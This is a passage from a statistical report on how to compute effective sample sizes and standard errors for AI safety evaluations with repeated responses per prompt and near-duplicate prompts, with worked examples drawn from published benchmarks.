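With 25 repeats per prompt, n_eff reaches 91% of its limit. Infinitely many repeats would reduce the standard error only from 0.57 to 0.54 percentage points, whereas adding 200 prompts with 25 repeats each would double n_eff to about 1,220.

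Bay and Yearick estimated the limit from records of two Llama 3 models that attempted each maths problem 10,000 times. The correlation between attempts at the same problem was between 0.41 and 0.61, depending on the model and the problem set. For estimating average accuracy over similar problems, each problem was therefore worth at most 1.6 to 2.5 independent observations.

The limit also means that τ depends on how many repeats the testers chose, whereas for a Markov chain it is a fixed property of the chain. A pilot test with five repeats per prompt would have τ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. If the testers used that value to plan a test with 25 repeats, they would expect an n_eff of 5,000/2.2, or about 2,270, but the actual n_eff would be about 610. They can reuse ρ from the pilot, but they need to recalculate τ for the new number of repeats.

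Discarding the start of a run, known as burn-in, does not help either. In his introduction, Geyer describes it as just one way, and not a very good way, to find a good starting point. Every repeat of a prompt starts from the same text, so the first response is as representative as the last. Dropping the first five responses to each prompt would lower n_eff from 610 to 597. Dropping the first 1,000 lines of a file in prompt order would remove 40 whole prompts and lower n_eff to 488.

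Thinning is worse. Keeping every 25th line of a file in prompt order leaves one response per prompt, which removes the correlation but also discards most of the information, and n_eff falls to 200. In the shuffled file, the correlation is 0.0014 at every distance, so keeping every fifth line doesn't reduce it. The remaining 1,000 responses have an n_eff of about 410.

### Why grouping is better even in prompt order

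The lag-based method works best on a file in prompt order. If the autocorrelations were known exactly, Geyer's rule would add up all 24 positive values, then stop, giving τ = 8.2. With real data, the result would have sampling error, but the method would still be estimating the correct value.

The Markov chain correction would also add noise. A file of 5,000 responses has 119,700 pairs that are 1 to 24 lines apart, but only 60,000 of them join two responses to the same prompt. The others have a true correlation of zero, so they add only random error, and a longer window includes more of them. Sokal's window would extend to about lag 41, and 71% of the pairs within it would join different prompts. Direct grouping uses only the 60,000 informative pairs and needs no rule for choosing a window length.

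The batch means method comes closest to grouping responses directly by prompt. If each batch contains all the responses to one prompt and no others, the batch averages are the prompt averages, and the method gives the ordinary standard error for a sample of 200 prompts. This works only if the batches match the prompts, because batches of 20 responses, for example, would split most prompts between two batches and miss part of the correlation, giving an n_eff of about 960.

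For chains, Geyer prefers a few long batches, since nobody knows in advance how far the correlation extends. Twenty batches of 250 responses would each cover ten whole prompts, so the variance estimate would be right on average, but it would be noisier than one based on the 200 prompt averages. If 6.4% of prompts are weak and the rest never fail, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 43% of its value with 20 batches and 30% with 200 prompt averages. Testers know where each prompt's responses end, so they have no reason to accept the larger error.

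Using the order of the file also hides the choice between two target rates. When the file is in prompt order, the autocorrelations come from differences between prompts, so the resulting n_eff of 610 applies to the prompt-population rate. The same responses have an n_eff of about 7,100 for the fixed-prompt rate. A tester who groups the responses by prompt has to decide which n_eff to calculate, but one who gives a program only a column of labels may not notice that there is a choice.

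The lag-based method can capture correlation between similar prompts, which grouping by prompt misses. If the testers list similar prompts next to each other, a long enough window will include some of that correlation, but sorting the prompts alphabetically could remove it from the estimate. Treating similar prompts as one group includes the correlation regardless of their order.

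## What correction fits repeated answers to the same prompts?

Testers who know which prompt produced each response can correct for repeats without estimating autocorrelations. They can average the scores within each prompt, use a cluster-robust formula, resample whole prompts, or fit a model of how prompts differ. If a test has many prompts with the same number of repeats each, the first three methods give nearly the same standard error for the rate across the population of prompts. The choice of method matters more when there are few prompts, the number of repeats varies, or the quantity being estimated isn't a simple average.

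To compare the methods, suppose that all 100 harmful responses in the running example came from 13 of the 200 prompts. Out of 25 repeats each, these prompts gave 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 harmful responses.

### One average per prompt

The simplest method reduces the 5,000 scores to 200 averages. Let ȳᵢ be the share of harmful responses to prompt i, and ȳ the average of these shares. The standard error is

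SE = √[Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (J(J − 1))]

which is the ordinary formula for J independent observations. In the example the sum of squares is 1.293, so the standard error is √(1.293/39,800), or 0.57 percentage points. The design effect gave the same result for ρ = 0.3, but this calculation doesn't need an estimate of ρ.

Miller recommends this method for evaluations that sample several answers per question. It assumes that the testers drew the prompts independently, but it still works if answers to the same prompt are correlated in any way, for example because two of them share a random seed.

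The fixed-prompt rate depends only on the variation within prompts, so its standard error is

SE = (1/J) × √[Σᵢ ȳᵢ(1 − ȳᵢ) / (m − 1)]

or 0.17 points in the example. This version needs at least two repeats per prompt, and they must be independent.

Researchers still confuse the two targets. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools over several steps, and ran most of them 64 times per question on GAIA and FRAMES, two sets of research questions. For confidence intervals, they recommend the formula for independent responses, with the total number of runs as the sample size. The paper also gives the correct variance for a wider population of questions, with separate terms for differences between questions and between runs. At the correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 they measured on GAIA, the recommended formula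 makes the standard error for that population 4.5 to 7 times too small.

With few prompts, the multiplier 1.96 is also too small, because a handful of averages gives only a rough estimate of their spread. The usual remedy is a t-distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten prompts, the multiplier is 2.26, which makes the interval 15% wider. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a similar problem, in which each person writes several of the texts that a classifier labels. The intervals were accurate only after she adjusted both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom.

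Anglin also found that symmetric intervals were among the least accurate for proportions near 0 or 1. She recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which moves the centre towards one half and cannot extend below zero. With n_eff = 610 and an observed rate of 2%, the Wilson interval runs from 1.2% to 3.4%, compared with 0.9% to 3.1% for the symmetric one.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

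A cluster-robust standard error starts from the individual scores and adds the products of deviations within each group. Miller's version is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (yᵢ,c − ȳ)(yⱼ,c − ȳ)

where SE₀ is the standard error for independent scores, c runs over the groups, and i and j run over the scores within a group. If two responses to a prompt tend to lie on the same side of the average, their products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

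The first term is practically the sum of squared deviations divided by n². Adding the cross-products turns the whole expression into

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ_c [Σᵢ (yᵢ,c − ȳ)]²

so each group contributes the square of its total deviation. With m repeats per prompt, that total is m(ȳ_c − ȳ), and the formula becomes Σ(ȳ_c − ȳ)²/J². This is the formula for prompt averages with J² in place of J(J − 1). For 200 prompts the difference is a quarter of a percent. For ten prompts the cluster-robust standard error is 5% smaller, and together with the multiplier 1.96 it gives an interval 18% shorter than the t-interval. Many statistics programs multiply the variance by J/(J − 1) to remove the first of these errors.

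Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same maths questions in ten languages. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of ρ from his ratios, which assumes that all groups in a benchmark are the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions per group | SE if independent | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied ρ |
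|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP has the largest groups and the highest correlation, so its 9,622 questions are equivalent to only about 1,030 independent ones. The groups here contain different questions on shared material, but the same formula applies to repeated answers to one question.

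### Unequal repeats

Repeats can be unequal because some requests fail or because the testers add more for certain prompts. The pooled share of harmful responses then gives prompts with more repeats more weight. If the number of repeats has nothing to do with risk, both the pooled share and the average of the prompt averages are unbiased, but their precision differs. For the pooled share, the design effect is

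1 + (Σᵢ mᵢ²/n − 1)ρ

where mᵢ is the number of repeats of prompt i. Suppose 100 prompts have 5 repeats each and 100 have 45, again 5,000 in all. At ρ = 0.3 the design effect rises from 8.2 to 13, and n_eff falls from 610 to 385. The average of the prompt averages has an n_eff of about 529, so it is the better estimate here.

If the number of repeats depends on a prompt's risk, the pooled share is also biased. Suppose the testers give each of the 13 failing prompts another 100 repeats, and they keep failing at the same rates. Now 500 of the 6,300 responses are harmful, so the pooled share is 7.9%, while the average of the prompt averages is still 2%. Standard errors, including clustered ones, don't measure this bias.

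### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. In the cluster bootstrap, each new sample consists of 200 prompts drawn with replacement from the original 200, along with all of each prompt's repeats. The tester recalculates the result for several thousand such samples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a simple average with equal repeats, the bootstrap standard error converges to √(Σ(ȳᵢ − ȳ)²/J²), which is also the cluster-robust standard error.

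Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. It is useful for ratios, medians and comparisons that involve several models. Żatuchin, for example, used it to compare the sources cited in responses that named a professional with those cited in responses that didn't. Resampling individual responses instead of whole prompts would have made his intervals about a third too narrow.

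In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten models search for 95 known software vulnerabilities, with four passes each. When given a written briefing on the code beforehand, the models succeeded at least once in 514 of the 950 combinations of model and vulnerability, compared with 493 without it. Resampling whole vulnerabilities gave an interval of −6 to 47 for the difference of 21, so the briefing may not have helped.

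Some researchers also resample the repeats within each selected prompt. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes this hierarchical bootstrap for computer-use agents, drawing scenarios, then settings within each scenario, then runs within each setting. The paper is right that resampling runs alone misses the differences between scenarios. But the prompt averages already contain the randomness of individual responses, so resampling the responses too counts it twice. At ρ = 0.3 with many prompts, this makes the standard error about 13% too large with two or three repeats per prompt and 4% too large with 25.

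Anglin's simulations show the same pattern. The hierarchical bootstrap gave intervals that were too wide when each person had written only a few texts, but it performed better than the cluster bootstrap when each had written a moderate number. The extra width probably offsets the cluster bootstrap's tendency to give intervals that are too narrow in small samples.

Resampling cannot add a kind of prompt that the test missed. If only two of the 200 prompts ever failed, about 13% of the bootstrap samples would contain neither, and the interval would extend to zero. Its upper end would depend entirely on those two prompts.

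### Estimating ρ

A tester who only wants a standard error can use the prompt averages and stop there. An estimate of ρ is still useful for planning the next test, or for correcting a published result that gives only totals. The standard method is analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With m repeats per prompt, the two mean squares are

MSB = m × Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (J − 1)

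MSW = m × Σᵢ ȳᵢ(1 − ȳᵢ) / [J(m − 1)]

MSW estimates the variance within a prompt. MSB estimates that variance plus m times the variance between prompts, because randomness in the responses also spreads the prompt averages apart. Subtracting MSW removes this noise, and the estimate is

ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1) × MSW]

In the example, MSB is 0.1624 and MSW is 0.0137, so ρ̂ = 0.1487/0.4908, or 0.30. The same mean squares give the standard errors, which are √(MSB/n) = 0.57 percentage points for the prompt-population rate and √(MSW/n) = 0.17 percentage points for the fixed-prompt rate.

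Mustahsan and colleagues omit the subtraction and use the raw variance of the task averages as the variance between tasks. This hardly matters with 64 runs per task, but with five, the estimate of ρ would be about 0.39 when the true value is 0.3, and about 0.17 when it is zero. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares configurations of AI agents, corrects for this noise and uses only configurations with at least three completed runs.

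Leaving out incomplete runs can introduce bias if crashes are more common on some tasks than others. Mustahsan and colleagues instead counted timeouts and other failed runs as wrong answers, so their correlation partly measures how often the same task crashes.

For unequal repeats, the m in these formulas becomes

m₀ = (n − Σᵢ mᵢ²/n) / (J − 1)

and MSB and MSW use each prompt's own number of repeats. With 100 prompts at 5 repeats and 100 at 45, m₀ is 24.9, almost the same as the average of 25. The unequal repeats therefore hardly change how ρ is estimated, even though they raise the design effect of the pooled share from 8.2 to 13.

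Having few prompts is a more serious problem, and extra repeats don't solve it. For normally distributed data, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

SE(ρ̂) ≈ (1 − ρ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] × √{2/[m(m − 1)(J − 1)]}

As m grows, this standard error approaches ρ(1 − ρ)√[2/(J − 1)], which for a given ρ depends only on the number of prompts, J. The version in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper has n(n − 1) in the denominator, where n is the number of tasks, so the standard error would wrongly shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n. For an agent with ρ = 0.30 on the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.06 even after 64 runs per question. Mustahsan and colleagues find that estimates of ρ settle after 8 to 32 runs, but the value they settle on is the one for those particular questions.

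Rare failures make the estimate of ρ even noisier. For 200 prompts with 25 repeats each and ρ = 0.3, the formula gives a standard error of 0.02 for ρ̂. If the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with a mean of 2%, the standard error is about 0.08, because a few prompts with high failure rates have a large influence. The resulting range for ρ is roughly 0.14 to 0.46, so the multiplier for the standard error under independence is between 2.1 and 3.5. With 20 prompts, the standard error of ρ̂ would be about 0.26, nearly as large as ρ itself.

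Estimates of ρ can also come out negative by chance, and some programs replace them with zero. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, encountered this when he simulated yes-or-no scores with built-in differences between groups and a standard program sometimes estimated zero variance between them. For the simulated scores, Miller's formula gave standard errors averaging 1.4 to 2.1 times the uncorrected ones, depending on the setting. An estimate of ρ = 0 from weakly correlated data is therefore a poor reason to skip the correction.

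### Modelling the differences between prompts

The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt's failure probability, pᵢ, comes from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Given pᵢ, the repeats are independent. The average of pᵢ is a/(a + b) and its variance is p(1 − p)/(a + b + 1), so

p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

An average of 2% and a ρ of 0.3 correspond to a = 0.047 and b = 2.29. When a is this small, most of the distribution lies very close to zero, so nearly all prompts almost never fail and a few fail often.

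The model also gives better estimates for single prompts. The estimate for a prompt with x failures in m repeats is (a + x)/(a + b + m). Three failures in five repeats give 42% instead of the raw 60%, and no failures in five give 0.6% instead of zero. Statisticians call this partial pooling because each estimate combines the prompt's own results with those of the other prompts.

Hierarchical models extend the idea to more levels. They usually express the log-odds, log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), as a sum of separate terms for the model, the topic, the prompt and so on. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The software uses Bayesian methods, starting from a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and updating it with the data to produce a posterior distribution. A tester can use the posterior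 to calculate the probability that a rate exceeds some limit, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't provide.

HiBayES fits its models with Markov chain Monte Carlo, so its posterior draws have their own effective sample size. This number measures how accurately the draws approximate the posterior distribution. With data from 200 prompts, running the program longer might raise the number from 400 to 4,000, but it would not add any prompts.

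To get the harmful-output rate, testers have to convert each prompt's log-odds to a probability and then average the probabilities. Converting the average log-odds instead gives the rate for the median prompt, which can be much lower. Suppose the log-odds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, and the average failure rate is 2%. The correlation between two labels for the same prompt is then about 0.3, as in the running example, and the median prompt fails only about 0.07% of the time.

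Mandujano Reyes shows that a model with one random term per group implies the same variance as Miller's formula if the correlation is the same in every group. If the correlation is much higher in some groups than in others, the two variances can differ, and he suggests comparing them as a check.

He also shows that omitting a level from the statistical model can reduce precision. He compared six small language models on 1,497 exam questions from 14 subjects. His first version had a term for the subject but none for the individual question, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding the question term lowered it to 0.0130 because it accounted for every model having answered the same questions.

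### How the methods perform in small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against normal-approximation intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred observations. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even when the questions were independent, 95% normal-approximation intervals for 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

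For grouped questions, they compared ordinary intervals, cluster-robust intervals, the bootstrap and a Bayesian beta-binomial model. Only the Bayesian model came close to the intended coverage at every sample size. A cluster-robust formula corrects for correlation, but it still estimates a variance from a few groups and relies on the average being roughly normal.

The simulation gave the Bayesian model an advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same beta-binomial model and priors. When they repeated the experiments with other true distributions, the Bayesian model's coverage was generally still no worse than that of the normal approximation. But in the main simulation the true rate was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so only about one case in 20 had a rate below 5%. The results are good evidence against using normal intervals for small tests, but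 weaker evidence that this prior suits a rate near 2%.

Luettgau and colleagues claim that their hierarchical models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation. They argue that averaging the repeats first, as conventional tests do, discards information and makes conclusions overconfident. That criticism does not apply to the standard error of a single rate. When every prompt has the same number of repeats, the 200 prompt averages give the same standard error as a cluster-robust formula that uses all 5,000 scores. The hierarchical model's advantage is in estimating rates for small subgroups, where it can draw on results from the other subgroups.

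*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 study that implements its models in HiBayES, compares simple intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on two uses of question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. The methods that ignored the grouping in the data gave biased estimates that could suggest false differences between models. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimate of how much reasoning helped was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

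A stable estimate is useful but not necessarily accurate. A prior and partial pooling pull estimates towards common values, so the estimates change less when data are removed, whether or not those values are right. The bootstrap has no such pull, so its estimate moves with the data. The true effect on a real benchmark is unknown, so the fourfold difference can't show which estimate was closer to it.

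For a test with at least a few dozen prompts and failures spread over many of them, I would use prompt averages with a t-distribution. This method needs the fewest assumptions and is easy to check. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when there are few prompts or when testers need rates for many small categories. Testers who use one should report the prior and try at least one other prior.

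### The correlations measured so far

Measured values of ρ vary widely. Earlier examples include 0.17 for sycophancy in Gemini models and 0.41 to 0.61 for Llama 3 models on maths problems. The table adds results from three other studies.

| Source | Outcome | Responses per prompt | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żatuchin | Response names a professional | 20 | 0.258 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Correct answer, GAIA | 64 | 0.30 to 0.77 |
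| Mustahsan and colleagues | Correct answer, FRAMES | 64 (8 for one agent) | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* | Vote between two models, Arena | almost always 1 | cannot be estimated |

Żatuchin's 20 responses per prompt came from four models, which named somebody at rates ranging from 9% to 38%. Two answers from the same model are probably more alike than two from different models, so 0.258 is likely too low for repeats of a single model.

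Grouping the Arena votes by prompt made almost no difference to the standard errors in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* because over 99.9% of the prompts for any given pair of models had exactly one vote. The median ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors was 1.000. With one vote per prompt (m = 1), the design effect is 1 whatever ρ is. The study also reports zero variance within Arena prompts, because a single vote has no spread to measure. Someone who sent each Arena prompt 20 times should expect the answers to be correlated, but could not use this study to predict how strongly.

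The GAIA results show that ρ depends on the model as well as the prompts. On the hardest questions, a search agent based on GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time, with a correlation of 0.30, while one based on GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.63. A value measured on one model can therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of reliability, because an agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others is predictable. When estimating an average over similar tasks, a high correlation means that repeats add little information. Both readings are correct. But a high correlation doesn't make an agent safe, since a model that gives harmful answers to the same prompts every time also has one.

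### A worked example from AIRBench

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) contains enough data on harmful responses to test the beta-binomial model. The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on all 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a set of harmful requests organized by type of risk. Each model answered every prompt 5 times in one run and 150 times in a separate run, at a temperature of 0.2. GPT-4o mini labeled the responses.

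The harmful-output rate barely changed between the runs, going from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and staying at 0.63% for Gemma. The number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma, because more repeats give each prompt more chances to fail but leave the expected rate unchanged.

The study did not fit a beta-binomial model, so the following calculation is this report's own. The model has two parameters, and the five-response run supplies two facts to determine them: the average rate and the share of prompts with at least one failure. The probability that a prompt never fails in N responses is

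P(no failures) = Πⱼ (b + j)/(a + b + j)

with j running from 0 to N − 1. For Qwen, this has to equal 1 − 771/5,694, or 0.865, at N = 5, while a/(a + b) has to equal 0.075. The solution is a = 0.044 and b = 0.546, so ρ = 0.63. For Gemma, a = 0.0069 and b = 1.08, so ρ = 0.48. Setting N = 150 then predicts how many prompts should fail in the long run.

The table includes a second model, in which the log-odds follow a normal distribution. It also has two parameters, fitted to the same two facts.

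| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts failing within 5, observed | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Prompts failing within 150, observed | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| Within 150, predicted by the beta model | 25.6% | 3.7% |
| Within 150, predicted by normal log-odds | about 31% | about 5.8% |
| ρ, beta model | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| ρ, normal log-odds | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The beta model predicts 1,456 failing prompts for Qwen, close to the 1,554 that failed. For Gemma it predicts 209, which is 28% fewer than the 290 that failed. The model with normally distributed log-odds predicts too many failing prompts for both.

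Gemma seems to have more prompts with a small but nonzero chance of failure than the fitted beta distribution predicts. A prompt that fails on average once in 200 responses has a 2.5% chance of failing at least once in five responses and a 53% chance in 150. Such prompts add almost nothing to the average rate or to ρ, so the five-response run gives little information about how many there are. The beta model assumes how many there are, because the two parameters that set the average and the correlation also fix the shape of the distribution near zero.

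Another count supports the same conclusion. Some prompts failed in the short run but never in the separate long run, which suggests that their failure probability is very low. The beta model predicts about six such prompts for Qwen and one for Gemma, and the study found seven for Qwen and eight for Gemma.

Errors by the judge could produce the same pattern. Wrongly flagging one harmless response in 10,000 would be enough to add about 80 failing prompts to Gemma's long run, while raising the measured rate by only 0.01 percentage points. When one author checked 200 responses, the judge agreed with the human label 80% of the time, and 19% of the responses it had flagged were not failures. That sample was far too small to detect an error rate of one in 10,000. The miss shows that the beta shape doesn't describe Gemma's labels, but some of the extra prompts may never have produced a harmful response.

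The choice of shape hardly affects the standard error of the rate, because both models give nearly the same ρ. With ρ = 0.63, Qwen's 28,470 short-run responses have an n_eff of about 8,100 for the prompt-population rate. The long run has 30 times as many responses but an n_eff of only about 9,000, so the standard error falls only from 0.29 to 0.28 percentage points. The beta-binomial model is adequate for estimating this standard error, but not for predicting how many prompts can ever fail.

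Repeated answers to the same prompt usually got the same label even though their wording almost always differed, so copied text doesn't explain the high correlation. Broadwater and Broadwater compared the short run with the first five responses of the long run and found only 181 identical responses out of 28,470 for Qwen and 11 for Gemma.

Similar prompts also tended to fail together. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the Qwen prompts that had not failed in the short run by their similarity to those that had. The top tenth contained 2.4 times as many prompts that failed in the long run as a random tenth would. AIRBench's 5,694 prompts share 314 labels for intent and category, about 18 prompts per label. The n_eff of 8,100 treats every prompt as an independent draw, so it is too high if prompts with the same label have similar failure rates.

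## How should near-duplicate prompts be counted?

In the AIRBench study, prompts that resembled a failing prompt were more likely to fail, so each extra prompt added less information than an independent one would. Many tests have this problem because testers rarely write every prompt from scratch. They fill one template with different topics, reword a request several ways, or show a language model a few good prompts and ask for more. These methods produce prompt families, groups of prompts that share a template, source or request.

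*CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, derived 10,709 prompts from 1,452 underlying harms. *SameFact* (2026) contains 300 matched pairs of safe and unsafe situations from 43 template families and labels each pair's family. Without such labels, families can be hard to find. Didenko and colleagues used 91 approved scenarios as seeds to generate the rest of GYROval's 225, yet only one pair of scenarios has a text similarity above 0.5, and that pair is an accidental copy.

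### Repeats within prompts within families

If testers also send each prompt several times, the data have two levels of grouping: repeats within prompts, and prompts within families. Suppose each family has k prompts with m repeats each. Let ρ be the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, as before, and ρ_F the correlation between responses to different prompts in the same family. Each response then has m − 1 partners with correlation ρ and m(k − 1) partners with correlation ρ_F, so

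Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ + m(k − 1)ρ_F

The ratio ρ_F/ρ is the share of the variation between prompts that comes from differences between families. If it is 1, all prompts in a family have the same probability of a harmful response. If it is 0, knowing a prompt's family does not help predict that probability.

Suppose the 200 prompts in the running example consist of 40 requests, each worded in five ways, with ρ = 0.3 and ρ_F = 0.16. The result then depends on which of three rates the testers want to estimate.

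| What a new run would change | Design effect | n_eff | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses only | 0.7 | about 7,100 | 0.17 points |
| Responses and wordings | 4.2 | about 1,190 | 0.41 points |
| Responses, wordings and requests | 24.2 | about 207 | 0.97 points |

Near-duplicate prompts do not harm an estimate of the fixed-prompt rate, but they increase the standard error for claims about other requests from the 0.57 points calculated for 200 unrelated prompts to 0.97 points.

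Prompt averages and cluster-robust errors give this larger standard error if testers group the scores by family instead of by prompt. This grouping also accounts for the correlation between repeats. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them. In one of its measurements, 195 prompt identifiers reduce to 75 groups, and treating every row of data as independent would overstate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

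Some researchers think averaging by family assumes the worst case. Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, tested whether language models refer distressed users to professional help. Their 840 prompts cover 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, with five wordings of each. To test whether extra context, such as an instruction to play a fictional character, changed the referral rate, they averaged the results for each symptom and ran paired t-tests on the 42 averages. In a footnote, they call this conservative because it assumes a correlation of 1.0 between all samples for a symptom.

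The t-test on the 42 symptom averages doesn't assume any particular correlation among the 20 prompts for a symptom. If those prompts gave independent results with variance σ², each average would have variance σ²/20, and the standard error of the overall mean would be σ/√840, the same as for 840 independent prompts. If the 20 results were identical, the standard error would be σ/√42. The test uses the observed spread of the averages, so it accounts for any correlation between these extremes. The only drawback is a slightly larger multiplier, 2.02 instead of 1.96.

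The study's regressions on severity are less conservative. They use all 840 results with terms for symptom and severity, so they treat five wordings of the same statement as separate evidence. If a statement tends to trigger referrals for reasons those terms don't cover, the p-values are too small.

### Duplication in two safety tests

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of prompts in AdvBench. They called a prompt unique if its similarity to every other prompt was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

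This percentage shows that duplication is common in AdvBench but does not determine an effective sample size, which also depends on the sizes of the groups of near-duplicates. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so about 57 are unique and 463 have at least one near-duplicate. If those 463 formed pairs that always got the same result, the test would be worth about 275 independent prompts. If they formed one large group that always got the same result, it would be worth just over one.

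*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts near-duplicates among the 200 prompts in its test of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Each prompt is split into overlapping strings of eight characters, and the similarity of two prompts is the number of strings they share divided by the number that appear in either. At a threshold of 0.80, 38 prompts were redundant, leaving 162 distinct ones. Ten groups contain more than one prompt, with sizes 12, 9, 7, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the other 152 prompts have no near-duplicates. All the near-duplicates came from ProtocolQA, a set of 66 questions about laboratory protocols.

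Jin and colleagues conclude that intervals that treat the 200 prompts as independent are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. Given the group sizes, this factor is correct only for a particular correlation.

### What 162 distinct prompts are worth

By the covariance identity, an equally weighted average over n prompts has an n_eff of n² divided by the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix.

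If results agree perfectly within each FUSE group and are otherwise independent, a group of g prompts contributes g² ones to the matrix. The ten groups contribute 144 + 81 + 49 + 16 + 36 + 8 = 334 and the single prompts add 152, for a total of 486. The average over all 200 prompts is then as precise as an average over 40,000/486, or about 82, independent prompts. An interval that treats all 200 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56, rather than 1.11.

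The effective sample size falls below the number of distinct prompts because the average gives them unequal weight. The group of 12 counts 12 times as much as a single prompt, so one chance result has a large effect. Giving each distinct prompt the same weight avoids this. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and Rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the results for prompts i and j, the formula becomes

n_eff = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼRᵢⱼ

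A prompt in a group of g then has weight 1/(162g). If results within each group agree perfectly, n_eff is 162. The table shows both averages for other correlations within groups, assuming one response per prompt and the same variance for every result.

| Correlation within groups | n_eff, all 200 weighted equally | n_eff, 162 distinct prompts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 169 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 167 |
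| 0.6 | 108 | 165 |
| 1 | 82 | 162 |

The figure of 162 therefore describes an average over distinct prompts well, whatever the correlation. For the plain average over all 200 prompts, it is right only if the correlation within groups is about 0.16.

### Deleting duplicates changes the rate

Testers who delete duplicates, or give each group the weight of one prompt, change the quantity they estimate, so the table doesn't mean they should always do so. In Jin and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.5 refused or returned nothing for 23.0% of the 200 prompts, but for 28.4% when each distinct prompt counted once. Neither rate corrects the other, because they describe different prompt sets. Some protocol questions appear up to 12 times in the full set but only once in the set of distinct prompts.

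This model's two rates differ only in their denominators, since 23.0% of 200 and 28.4% of 162 are both 46 prompts. If any of those 46 had belonged to a repeated group, it would have counted as less than one in the second calculation. So all 46 were single prompts, and the model answered all 48 prompts in the repeated groups.

The results for Opus 4.5 therefore agreed within every group, though similar wording may not be the reason. All 48 prompts come from ProtocolQA, and the model may simply answer most protocol questions. In that case the right family is the whole source, which is larger than any group of near-duplicates. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not always give near-duplicates the same result. Its rate moved from 10.5% to 10.9%, which is about 17.7 of 162 distinct prompts, and this would be a whole number if every group had agreed.

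Reweighting changed comparisons between models much less. Expected harm combines how often a model answers with how dangerous its answers are, and the rankings of the 12 models on this measure before and after reweighting had a rank correlation of 0.99.

Weights should depend on why the duplicates are there. In a random sample of real user requests, a request that appears 12 times is probably common, and deleting 11 copies would bias the estimate of everyday risk. Testers should keep all 12 and treat them as a group when they calculate the standard error. In a benchmark, the copies may be there only because its writers found one template easy to fill, so giving each distinct request equal weight is easier to defend. If different wordings sometimes get different results, averaging over a group is better than keeping one prompt from it, because the other prompts also contain information.

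### Groups or distances

Grouping requires a sharp boundary that may not exist. Suppose prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. A program that links every similar pair puts all three in one group, while a stricter one might separate C. If the true correlations are 0.5 for A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.25 for A and C, the entries of the correlation matrix sum to 5.5 and the effective sample size is 9/5.5, or 1.64. Treating all three as one group with a correlation of 0.5 for every pair gives 1.5, while separating C gives 2.25.

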